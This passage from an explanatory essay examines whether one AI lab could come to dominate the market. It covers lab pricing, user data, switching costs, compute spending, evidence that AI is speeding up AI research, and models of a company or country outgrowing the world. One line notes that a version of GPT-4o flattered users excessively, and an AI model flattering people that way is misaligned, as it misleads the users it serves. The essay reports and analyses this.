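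The result also depends on how the labs compete. In another economic model, named after Joseph Bertrand, firms with identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the running cost. Two labs would then sell an hour at $1, neither could pay for its training, and one would have to leave the market. If the best models became complete commodities, the market could therefore end in a monopoly, at least among labs that have to pay for their own training.

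Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand's model in November 2024. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and prices barely seemed to cover the leading labs' running costs. The labs' models were also hard to tell apart. In blind comparisons, people could be expected to prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 percent of the time.

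Amodei said in 2026 that the labs' margins on serving customers were "very positive", and that models differ more than cloud services do. Goldstein and Salib also expect customers to keep paying for several models because each is better at some things. Models can differ in this way even if their average ratings are nearly equal. If half of all questions were about code, a model that people preferred for 75 percent of coding questions and 35 percent of the rest would be preferred for 55 percent overall, and programmers would still pay extra for it.

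The cloud comparison is weaker on switching costs. A company that has kept its databases with one cloud provider for ten years would face a long and risky move, but it can often switch AI models by changing a few settings and testing the results. That should make the labs' margins thinner than cloud providers' unless their models remain noticeably different from one another.

Goldstein and Salib imagine that by 2045 four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue and keep about 1 percent of it as profit. Their prices cover little more than the cost of energy and computing. The scenario illustrates that huge revenue doesn't prove market power, but it leaves unclear who pays for new models. Elsewhere in the essay, they say that a lab may need to charge high prices for a few months to make the next advance worthwhile. Such a period of high prices is more consistent with several labs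 continuing to invest.

### How cheaply can a rival follow?

Goldstein and Salib argue that those high prices can't last, because open-weight models with similar abilities arrive about six months later. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained numbers, so that other companies can run it. They give two reasons why it is cheap to follow the leading labs. First, the research group Epoch AI estimates that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability about every eight months. Second, ability rises slowly with computing power, so a lab that spends much less can build a model that is only slightly worse.

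The first reason is weaker than it sounds. If the leaders' spending triples each year while the cost of matching an old model halves every eight months, a follower has to spend about a third of the leader's current training bill to stay six months behind. Staying a year behind costs about 12 percent of that bill, and two years just over 1 percent. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a company can follow cheaply at two years' distance, while staying six months behind still takes billions of dollars if the leader is spending tens of billions.

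Copying can reduce costs further. In distillation, a developer trains its model on answers from a better one, which saves some of the work of discovering how to produce them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending only about $5 million to train its V3 model in late 2024. V3 was better than GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible, but Goldstein and Salib point out that labs using the published method don't have to pay for that research again.

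The second reason depends on how much customers value a small difference. If a model's error rate is proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power of −0.05, the model from a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing makes about 12 percent more errors. Someone drafting an email may not notice, but a company whose agent works through a hundred steps in a row will, because one mistake can ruin the whole job.

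Businesses in 2025 did seem to care whether a model was a few months behind. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, surveyed them and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together accounted for 77 percent of use, Meta's Llama models, which Meta gives away, for 9 percent, and DeepSeek for 1 percent. Some buyers may have avoided DeepSeek because it is Chinese, or lacked the staff to run a model themselves. But a free model a few months behind would probably have won more customers if it had been a close substitute for most tasks.

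New companies with enough money have also been able to get near the top. Korinek and Vipra report that Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding. They also counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4 by November 2024, 20 months after its release. In their September 2023 draft, they had described a market in which OpenAI was clearly ahead.

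### Do models improve with use?

The next worry is a data feedback loop, in which a better model attracts more users, whose conversations help the lab improve it further. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, lists this loop among the forces that could tip the market, but says network effects are weaker for AI models than for social media.

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright have worked out when such a loop protects a leader. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, write the value of a product to each customer as

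value = s + f(N)

Here s is the product's value without any learning, N is the number of customers the firm has learned from, and f(N) is the value of what it has learned, which stops rising once N is large enough. If two firms are otherwise equal and both have more to learn, the one ahead keeps winning, because each new customer adds to its lead.

A newcomer with a better product can still overtake an established assistant. For example, the established assistant might be worth $20 a month without learning, plus $6 from user data, which is all it can gain that way. A new assistant might be worth $23 at launch and could gain $5 from user data. It would start out worth $3 less than the established one but end up worth $2 more. Its maker can sell it cheaply while it learns, if investors are willing to wait.

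In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright explain why data often protects a leader less than people expect. More data may soon stop improving the product, the data may become outdated, or rivals may be able to buy similar data or copy the improvement. A smart thermostat soon learns when its owner likes the heating on, which helps explain why Nest faces strong competition. A driver assistance system, however, has to cope with rare events such as dust storms, so the last 1 percent of accuracy takes a great deal of driving data and is worth far more than the first.

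Chatbots seem closer to the thermostat. Goldstein and Salib argue that user data now matters very little, since labs make most of their progress through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem with a checkable answer many times, and the lab adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Engineers have to build the problems and the virtual environments where the model practises, but they don't need millions of users. Patel mentions companies that appear to specialise in this work, so a newcomer may be able to buy some of it. Too much user feedback can even do harm. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered people excessively.

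Goldstein and Salib probably go too far in calling user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". A lab whose coding agent has millions of users can see which real tasks it fails at and turn those failures into practice problems. Agents that handle money or run machinery may also resemble the driver assistance system, in that their rare mistakes appear only after heavy use. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that training an AI electrician, for example, might require learning from people on the job.

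Economists Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor, interviewed in PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative*, also reject the idea that a large store of data determines market power by itself. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026), a commentary sceptical of antitrust intervention, lists substitutes for such a store, including licensed collections, computer-generated data and distillation. These are enough to get a newcomer started, though they may not reveal rare failures.

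The record of the past few years is better evidence than any of these arguments. ChatGPT gave OpenAI far more user data than its competitors had in 2023, so a strong feedback loop should have increased its market share. Menlo Ventures' surveys of business use show that its share fell. The 2024 figures come from an earlier Menlo report that Willison (2024) quotes.

| Lab | End of 2023 | 2024 | Mid-2025 |
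|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 32% |

Menlo has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and other surveys give OpenAI a larger share. But those surveys also show that Anthropic was gaining on OpenAI. Either the feedback loop was weak, or other advantages easily outweighed it.

### Does memory make it hard to leave?

An assistant that remembers a user's job, family and writing style is more useful to that user than an equally capable one that doesn't. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning. It creates a switching cost that grows the longer someone uses the product, but it isn't a network effect, because one person's history doesn't make the product better for anyone else.

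If each month of memory adds $1 to an assistant's monthly value to a customer, up to $10, then after ten months a rival has to be $10 a month better or cheaper to win that customer. The rival has no such disadvantage with someone who has never used an assistant. Memory therefore helps a lab keep its existing customers but not win new ones, and it matters more as fewer people are left to sign up.

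Hagiu and Wright found that memory becomes more powerful when a product also learns from its users as a group. People who know they will become attached to an assistant then want to choose the one they expect others to choose, since it will improve the most. This is a network effect, and expectations can determine the winner, as they did with QWERTY keyboards. But it would require strong learning both from each user and across users, and the evidence for learning across users is poor.

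Memory is also fairly easy to move. A user can ask one assistant to write down what it knows about them and give the summary to another, though some detail will be lost. In a big company, passwords, permissions and security checks may be a greater obstacle. Amodei told Patel that large firms take months longer than start-ups to adopt even a simple coding tool, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it. The same checks make switching suppliers slower.

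#### Do developers tie customers to one lab?

A model could also benefit from a cross-side network effect if software companies built products that worked only with that model. Catalini and colleagues describe how older platforms locked in customers by accumulating such applications and the developers who make them. This lock-in worked for the PlayStation because games written for one console wouldn't run on another.

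Most products built on AI models are easier to move. They send requests to the model over the internet, and a developer can redirect those requests to another lab's model. The developer still has to rewrite some instructions and test the results, because two models rarely respond in the same way. In the Menlo survey that Willison quotes, some businesses moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once Anthropic's model became the best available. The reasons businesses gave most often for switching models were security and safety (46 percent), price (44 percent) and performance (42 percent).

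Developers' habits may still slow a leader's decline. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* attributes OpenAI's position partly to how widely other companies had connected its models to their software. Such connections give an established lab time to respond to a better rival, but they didn't stop OpenAI's share from falling in Menlo's surveys.

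### Could the largest agent get the best prices?

Agranat and Gal (2025) argue in *Fueling Concentration* that the debate about data has distracted people from a more familiar network effect. When many shoppers let the same agent buy for them, the agent can threaten to take all of their business elsewhere. Shops then offer it better terms, which attract more shoppers and further increase its bargaining power. The agent can also combine customers from unrelated markets, so a shop like Target, which sells both tomatoes and flashlights, would risk losing the buyers of both.

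For example, a retailer might give a 2 percent discount to an agent with 10 percent of its customers and a 5 percent discount to an agent with 25 percent. A household that spends $400 a month there would save $8 with the smaller agent and $20 with the larger. Many people would put up with a slightly worse assistant to save another $12 a month. Agranat and Gal add that competition law may not catch such an agent in time, because a 25 percent share is well below the level usually needed for a company to count as dominant.

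The threat works only if the agent can carry it out. An agent whose users have told it to buy from Target can't move their purchases to Walmart. A shop may also prefer to refuse all such discounts, since giving one to the first agent encourages others to demand the same. Smaller agents could negotiate together, as independent grocers do through buying groups, if competition law allowed it. Agranat and Gal argue from network science and present no measurements. Several large hubs can coexist in the kind of network they describe, so their argument supports an outcome with a few big agents at least as much as one with a single big agent.

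A company could also dominate the market for agents without dominating the market for models. The company with the most popular shopping agent could buy its AI from whichever lab was cheapest that month, and its size would then increase competition between the labs. The bargaining argument is a reason to expect a single dominant lab only if a lab owns the leading agent and runs it on its own model.

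### What the market looked like in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best revenue figures, changed places during the year. The table shows their run rates (recent revenue converted to a yearly amount). The figures up to the summer come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's autumn figure is from a regulatory filing described in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), and OpenAI's is an estimate in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

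| | End of 2025 | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $21 billion | over $40 billion | about $70 billion |
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $65 billion | $81 billion |
| Anthropic's share of the two | 30% | about 62% | about 54% |

These percentages leave out Google and all other companies, and the dates for the two companies differ by up to about a month. Still, Anthropic went from less than half of OpenAI's revenue to well ahead of it in about seven months, and OpenAI then made up much of the difference. A market with strong lock-in would not behave like this. But swings this large also mean that one company could suddenly pull far ahead, so a market that is balanced in November may not be balanced a year later. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth could slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

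Technical leadership changed even faster. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November. At least two companies, then, could produce a model capable of ranking first. But a lead of a few weeks on an index gives little commercial advantage, and an index can hide large differences between tasks.

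Many customers also use more than one lab. a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies in which around 85 percent had adopted OpenAI's products and nearly 55 percent Anthropic's, so at least roughly 40 percent must have used both. In a separate survey of 100 technology chiefs at very large companies, a16z found that OpenAI still received about 56 percent of spending on models, far more than its share of use in Menlo's survey. The two surveys measured different things and covered different companies, but neither found a monopoly. A customer who already pays two suppliers can also easily move work from one to the other.

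Prices have fallen quickly, too. Goldstein and Salib say that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its o3 model in early 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. A customer's bill may fall by less, because newer models often use many more tokens to work through a problem. Falling prices don't rule out market power, since costs have fallen as well, but they do suggest that no lab felt safe enough from competitors to keep the savings.

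The evidence best fits a market with a few firms at the frontier and commoditised models behind them. Vipra and Korinek (2024) predicted something similar, with the most capable models becoming concentrated and "quite intense" competition among the rest. This pattern also fits Amodei's comparison with the cloud, although the ranking of AI labs has been less stable than that comparison might suggest. The number of leading labs could still shrink. Anthropic's filing lists about $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and few companies could raise that much to challenge it. If training budgets keep growing faster than what customers will pay, ordinary costs could reduce three or four leaders to two.

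## Could a lead in AI grow until no rival can catch up?

High training costs alone might leave two or three leading labs. The argument for a single dominant company depends on a lead that keeps growing because better AI helps its owner build still better AI. By December 2026, AI had probably begun to speed up AI research. But a lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals, and both Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have sped up.

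### When does a lead widen?

Fast growth alone doesn't widen a relative lead. Suppose one lab's AI has an ability of 1.2 on some scale and its rival's has 1. If both triple every year, they reach about 292 and 243 after five years, and the leader is still 20 percent ahead.

The lead widens if the leader grows faster than its rival. If the leader triples its ability each year and the rival doubles, the ratio between them rises by half every year. A starting ratio of 1.2 becomes 1.2 × 1.5⁵, or about 9, after five years, and the rival then needs more than three further years to reach the leader's year-five level.

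The lead also widens if growth gets faster as ability increases, even when both labs follow the same rule. For example:

dK/dt = 0.1K²

K is a lab's ability, and the left side is how fast it rises. The yearly growth rate is 0.1K, so the leader initially grows at 12 percent a year and the rival at 10 percent. A lab that starts at K₀ reaches K₀/(1 − 0.1K₀t) after t years.

| Year | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
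|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 8.3 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 |

The formula gives the leader infinite ability about twelve days after the last row, so in reality something would slow it down first, such as a shortage of chips. But in the example the leader is less than 40 percent ahead in year 4 and then pulls away, which shows why a close race doesn't reassure people who expect a runaway lead.

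A lead can also shrink under the same kind of equation. If the right side is 0.1√K instead of 0.1K², a 20 percent lead falls to about 10 percent after 20 years. AI research could behave like this if the easy discoveries come first and each new one takes more work. Which version is more accurate depends on whether AI improves at research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### How much is a six-month lead worth?

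In the table, the rival takes 20 months to reach the leader's starting ability of 1.2, then follows the leader's path with a constant diffusion lag (the time a follower needs to match what the leader can already do) of 20 months. The ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's still grows from 1.2 to 51, because the leader's ability multiplies by a larger factor in each successive 20 months.

If ability grows by a factor of G each year and the follower is L years behind, then

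gap = G^L

| Growth per year | Three-month lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Goldstein and Salib's estimate that open-weight models trail the leaders by about six months is therefore less reassuring if progress accelerates. If ability grew a hundredfold each year, followers would have to cut their lag to about six weeks to keep the gap at 1.7 times.

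Followers might keep up, because AI can also speed up copying. If discovery and copying both become ten times as fast, a six-month lag shrinks to about 18 days, and the gap in capability stays the same. But followers would have weaker AI to help them, and a large training run or a new data centre still takes months.

A tenfold gap may also matter less than it sounds. If the scale measures computing power, adjusted for better training methods, then by the earlier rule of thumb the follower's model would make about 12 percent more errors than the leader's. With a gap of 1.7 times, it would make only about 3 percent more. Neither difference would by itself put the leader beyond competition.

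### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a November report for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further.

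Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Individual researchers report larger gains. METR (2026) cites an estimate of about fourfold from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, but urges caution about the estimate. Anthropic also says its contributors add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa starts from that figure in METR's *Notes* and argues that the true gain per researcher is plausibly more than twofold.

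When AI speeds up a lab's researchers, the lab as a whole speeds up by less. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. A lab with more computing power can run more of its experiments at once, so the labs with the most computing power may gain the most from faster researchers.

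AI models also remain weak at some of the judgement that research needs. METR tested this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. People therefore still have to choose much of what to work on, which limits self-improvement for now.

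#### What the pretraining data show

OpenAI provided another kind of evidence on 22 November. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a language model, a lab trains the model to predict the next fragment of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about that fragment. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely fragments. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity.

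Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The losses measure how well each model predicted the same set of OpenAI's own code, which was not in the models' training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

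This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. OpenAI made most of that progress in the later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning.

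The long flat stretch also suggests an ordinary explanation for the sudden drop. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power that had since become available. On this account, the slope is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it may soon flatten. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but the explanation is simpler than self-improvement and fits the timing.

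Broader measures of capability give some reason for caution. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of AI capability show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

#### Did the first lab to speed up stay ahead?

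The acceleration matters for dominance only if one lab keeps it to itself, and recent history suggests that rivals can match it. In a running thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by looking at each lab's best models separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, and it then caught up.

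nostalgebraist suspects that both labs gained from the same technique, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic merely got there later. This would weaken the case that coding agents caused Anthropic's acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points in the same direction. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models.

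METR's researchers saw evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see, so they may be right about the cause. But the sequence of events matters more to the question of whether a lead can last. OpenAI found a way to progress twice as fast, kept that advantage for about a year, and still lost the lead.

A future speed-up could be harder to match if it came from a model the leader never released. So far, labs have mostly sold their best tools to everybody, including their competitors' programmers.

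### Can revenue buy a lasting lead in computing power?

A lead could also compound as a lab reinvests its revenue, even without self-improving AI. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explained how in August 2026 on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He measures computing power by the electricity it uses. A megawatt typically costs a lab $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt. It can spend the difference on training a better model, which increases its revenue from the next megawatt.

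A lab that earns more from its computing power can also outbid its competitors. If the price of a megawatt of computing power rises to $25 million, a lab that earns $50 million from it still doubles its money. A competitor that earns $20 million from it would lose $5 million and do better to rent its machines to the leader. Dylan Patel says SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, already rents out computing power at $25 million to $40 million a megawatt, with Anthropic and Google among its customers.

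He estimates that OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less, and that each will end the year with more than 5. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.)

| Year | Computing power added worldwide | Share going to OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 gigawatts | about 30% |
| 2027 | 50 gigawatts | 40–50% |
| 2028 | about 70 gigawatts | 70–80%, if they reach 100 gigawatts between them |

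He concludes that the two labs are on course to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. That conclusion depends heavily on the last row, and he himself calls 100 gigawatts a very aggressive goal. If the labs took only half of the capacity added in 2028, they would have about 70 of the world's 200 or so gigawatts. Even if each year's chips were twice as efficient as the previous year's, which would favour the labs with the newest chips, their share would be about 45 percent of total computing power.

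The forecast is also for two dominant labs rather than one. Dylan Patel puts Anthropic and OpenAI at similar levels of computing power and gives no reason why either would outgrow the other. He names SpaceX and Meta as the only plausible third competitors, because they are building data centres without first promising the capacity to someone else.

#### Rising prices and scarce chips

As the labs' demand for computing power grows, its owners can charge more. If a lab rents a megawatt for $13 million and earns $50 million from it, it has $37 million left, enough to rent almost three more. If the price rises to $40 million, the lab has $10 million left, enough to rent a quarter of one. Chip and memory makers can raise their prices too, so suppliers could end up with much of the profit from the labs' success.

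High prices for computing power slow the leading labs' growth, but they hurt weaker labs even more, because those labs earn less from each megawatt. High prices therefore don't necessarily help anyone catch up. Dylan Patel also expects most computing power to sell for under $20 million a megawatt even at the end of 2027. Companies that build data centres usually need a customer's signed commitment before they can borrow the money, so they can't hold out for the best price.

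Factories also limit growth. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, which gets their mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Dylan Patel expects the industry to make only about 100 of these machines in 2030, because suppliers far down the chain have been slow to believe in the demand. The leading labs can triple their computing power each year only while their share of the world's total is growing. Once they have most of it, their computing power can't grow faster than the world's supply.

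This limits how fast the leaders can grow, but it doesn't protect the others. If two labs rent 80 percent of the new machines, everyone else shares the remaining 20 percent, however many machines there are.

#### Regulation and voluntary limits

In August, Dylan Patel thought regulation and safety concerns were already slowing the American labs. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and both leading labs were holding back models. A lab that can't sell its best model earns less from each megawatt, so it is less able to outbid others. American states were also restricting new data centres, which makes computing power scarcer.

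But a rule that delays sales without limiting what a lab does internally could widen the leader's advantage. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, worries that a government could make a lab wait six months before releasing a model. During those months the lab could use the model for its own research, while everyone else worked with an older one. At hundredfold growth per year, six months of growth would be a factor of ten.

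Limits on training itself would have the opposite effect. Pachocki proposes that labs adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A leader that stopped at such a limit would give its followers time to catch up. Kaplan responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own loss curve and welcoming shared measures. Kaplan also warned that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so a lab could obey a limit on loss and still pull ahead.

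### What can followers copy?

Computing power has not yet determined who can build a good model. Dylan Patel estimates that most leading Chinese labs have 100 to 200 megawatts each, with ByteDance as the exception. Anthropic will have at least 25 times as much by the end of 2026. Yet he says the Chinese models are not far behind, as far as the public can tell.

How labs use their computing power helps to explain this. By his estimate, about 40 percent serves customers and 50 percent goes to research, where staff try out ideas, many of which fail. Only about 10 percent goes to building the models they release. Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pretrain Mythos. A follower that learns which ideas worked can skip most of the experiments and spend its smaller budget on the final model.

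Some of those ideas concern the model's design, and others concern the text it learns from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han separated their effects by training small models with every combination of public designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

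The result may not hold for large models, but it suggests that a follower needs good data more than clever designs. A leader may find its data easier to protect than its designs, because researchers who change jobs can remember a design idea but not a huge private collection of carefully chosen text.

Selling the model removes some of this protection, because competitors can train on its answers. But a leading lab needs to sell its best model to pay for computing power. Dylan Patel expects labs to devote less computing power to customers as internal research becomes more valuable, and thinks they might keep their best models private for six months.

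Labs already protect what they know. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy could lengthen the diffusion lag just as faster growth makes each month of lag matter more, but it would be hard to maintain against hackers, spies and staff with job offers from competitors.

### Could one country or company outgrow everyone else?

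Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could change economic growth, applied the idea of accelerating growth to whole countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. But if AI and robots can do all human work, a country can use its output to make more workers, which produce more output and still more workers. Its growth rate would then rise with its size, as in the equation with K², and the largest economy could end up with more than 99 percent of world output. Davidson calls the argument speculative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

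The first complication is that other countries can trade with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded freely among themselves, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. A country or group of allies therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above that level. Britain's economy grew about eightfold relative to the rest of the world during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to around 70 percent.

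No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, American chipmakers would have to repeat decades of work. Davidson replies that a leader could cut its ties gradually or accept a temporary loss. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of total output would still have more than half, and at very high growth rates it would soon recover. The leader could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

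Davidson finds the objection that rivals could copy the leader most convincing. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology others had developed. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, even a graph in the announcement helped others build something similar. Foreigners could also take apart any robot or chip they managed to buy. Much of the new technology would probably appear abroad in the first place, because American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German factories, which already have the machines and workers.

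Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort and make the leading country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks the most likely case is an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips to try to outgrow authoritarian rivals. A small group that seized power might also try it.

Members of such an alliance would have reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

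#### The case of a single company

Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need to monopolize the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the available computing power. It would then have to use its advantage in thinking to gain control of physical things before a competitor caught up.

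The world has about $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other physical capital. Davidson imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left before its monopoly ends. If its factories and robots could double every month, it would have $512 trillion when the monopoly ended. But Davidson estimates that they would double once a year in the period just after AI matches human workers. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half a percent of the world's total.

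Davidson later added that a burst of improvement in AI software might come first and make the doublings faster. The company would still need its government to let it acquire the industrial strength of a great power. But a company has one advantage over a country, because its management can refuse deals that would help competitors catch up.

### Which early leads last?

Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research institute, built a model of the conditions under which a temporary lead becomes permanent. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, that differ in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their supply of hardware. The core of the model, in slightly simplified notation, is

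dx/dt = −a·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x − c·z

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, both as logarithms. The rates a and c are how fast each gap would close by itself, through copying for example. β is how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and ρ is how much better AI encourages wider use. If a and c are positive, the lead grows when

β·ρ > a·c

With a and c at 0.2 and β and ρ at 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead fades. Raising β and ρ to 0.9 raises the left side to 0.81, and an initial 10 percent lead in both quality and use would grow to about 21 percent after one year, 47 percent after two and 118 percent after three. A lead can therefore keep growing even if followers copy the technology and AI never improves itself.

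Hardware usually interrupts this process because the leader runs out of machines to run its AI on. But the leader can spend its higher income on more machines, so Sytsma's full model includes a feedback loop between income and hardware. The model also allows *a* to be negative, in which case better AI directly speeds up its own improvement.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs tended back towards equality. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

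| What drove the gap to 100 times | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Self-improving AI, with or without other causes | 1,942 |
| Income spent on hardware | 80 |
| Learning from wider use | 2 |

These results depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not odds. The technology gap's effect on its own growth was drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. It was positive in about 2,500 of the runs, meaning that AI improved itself from the start. Nearly 80 percent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of the other 1,500. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but saw only a one in ten chance that AI improves itself in this way would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent.

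A longer head start made large gaps more common but hardly affected whether the lead grew or faded. When investment responded quickly to higher productivity, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one. The share that tended back towards equality stayed near 20 percent.

Sytsma's model may exaggerate how long a company's lead lasts. At the fastest rate of copying that Sytsma tested, closing half of a technology gap takes 2.3 years. Anthropic seems to have needed only about a year to match OpenAI's speed-up from reasoning models. Staff move between labs more easily than between hostile countries, and customers can switch labs too. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, which it can't yet do.

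Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger policy restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and data-centre construction. At full strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only about 12 percent of cases with it. Acting earlier raised the success rate with self-improving AI to about 25 percent.

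## Could a dominant AI company take over the marketplaces too?

A lab that pulled ahead in AI and stayed there would still have no restaurants or couriers. To become the single dominant company, it would also have to gain control of markets such as food delivery. It could try to do this by bundling a marketplace into an assistant that people already use, by keeping its best model for its own businesses, or by replacing the people on one side of a market with machines. Replacing people with machines has the best record against an established marketplace so far, based on driverless taxis in San Francisco.

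### What Baker and Amodei actually said

The August 2026 quarrel over whether Anthropic might become the world's only private company began when Gavin Baker repeated what others had told him about Dario Amodei. According to Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*, Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, called the statement "completely false". Baker thanked Douglas for the correction, but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of it and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public messaging.

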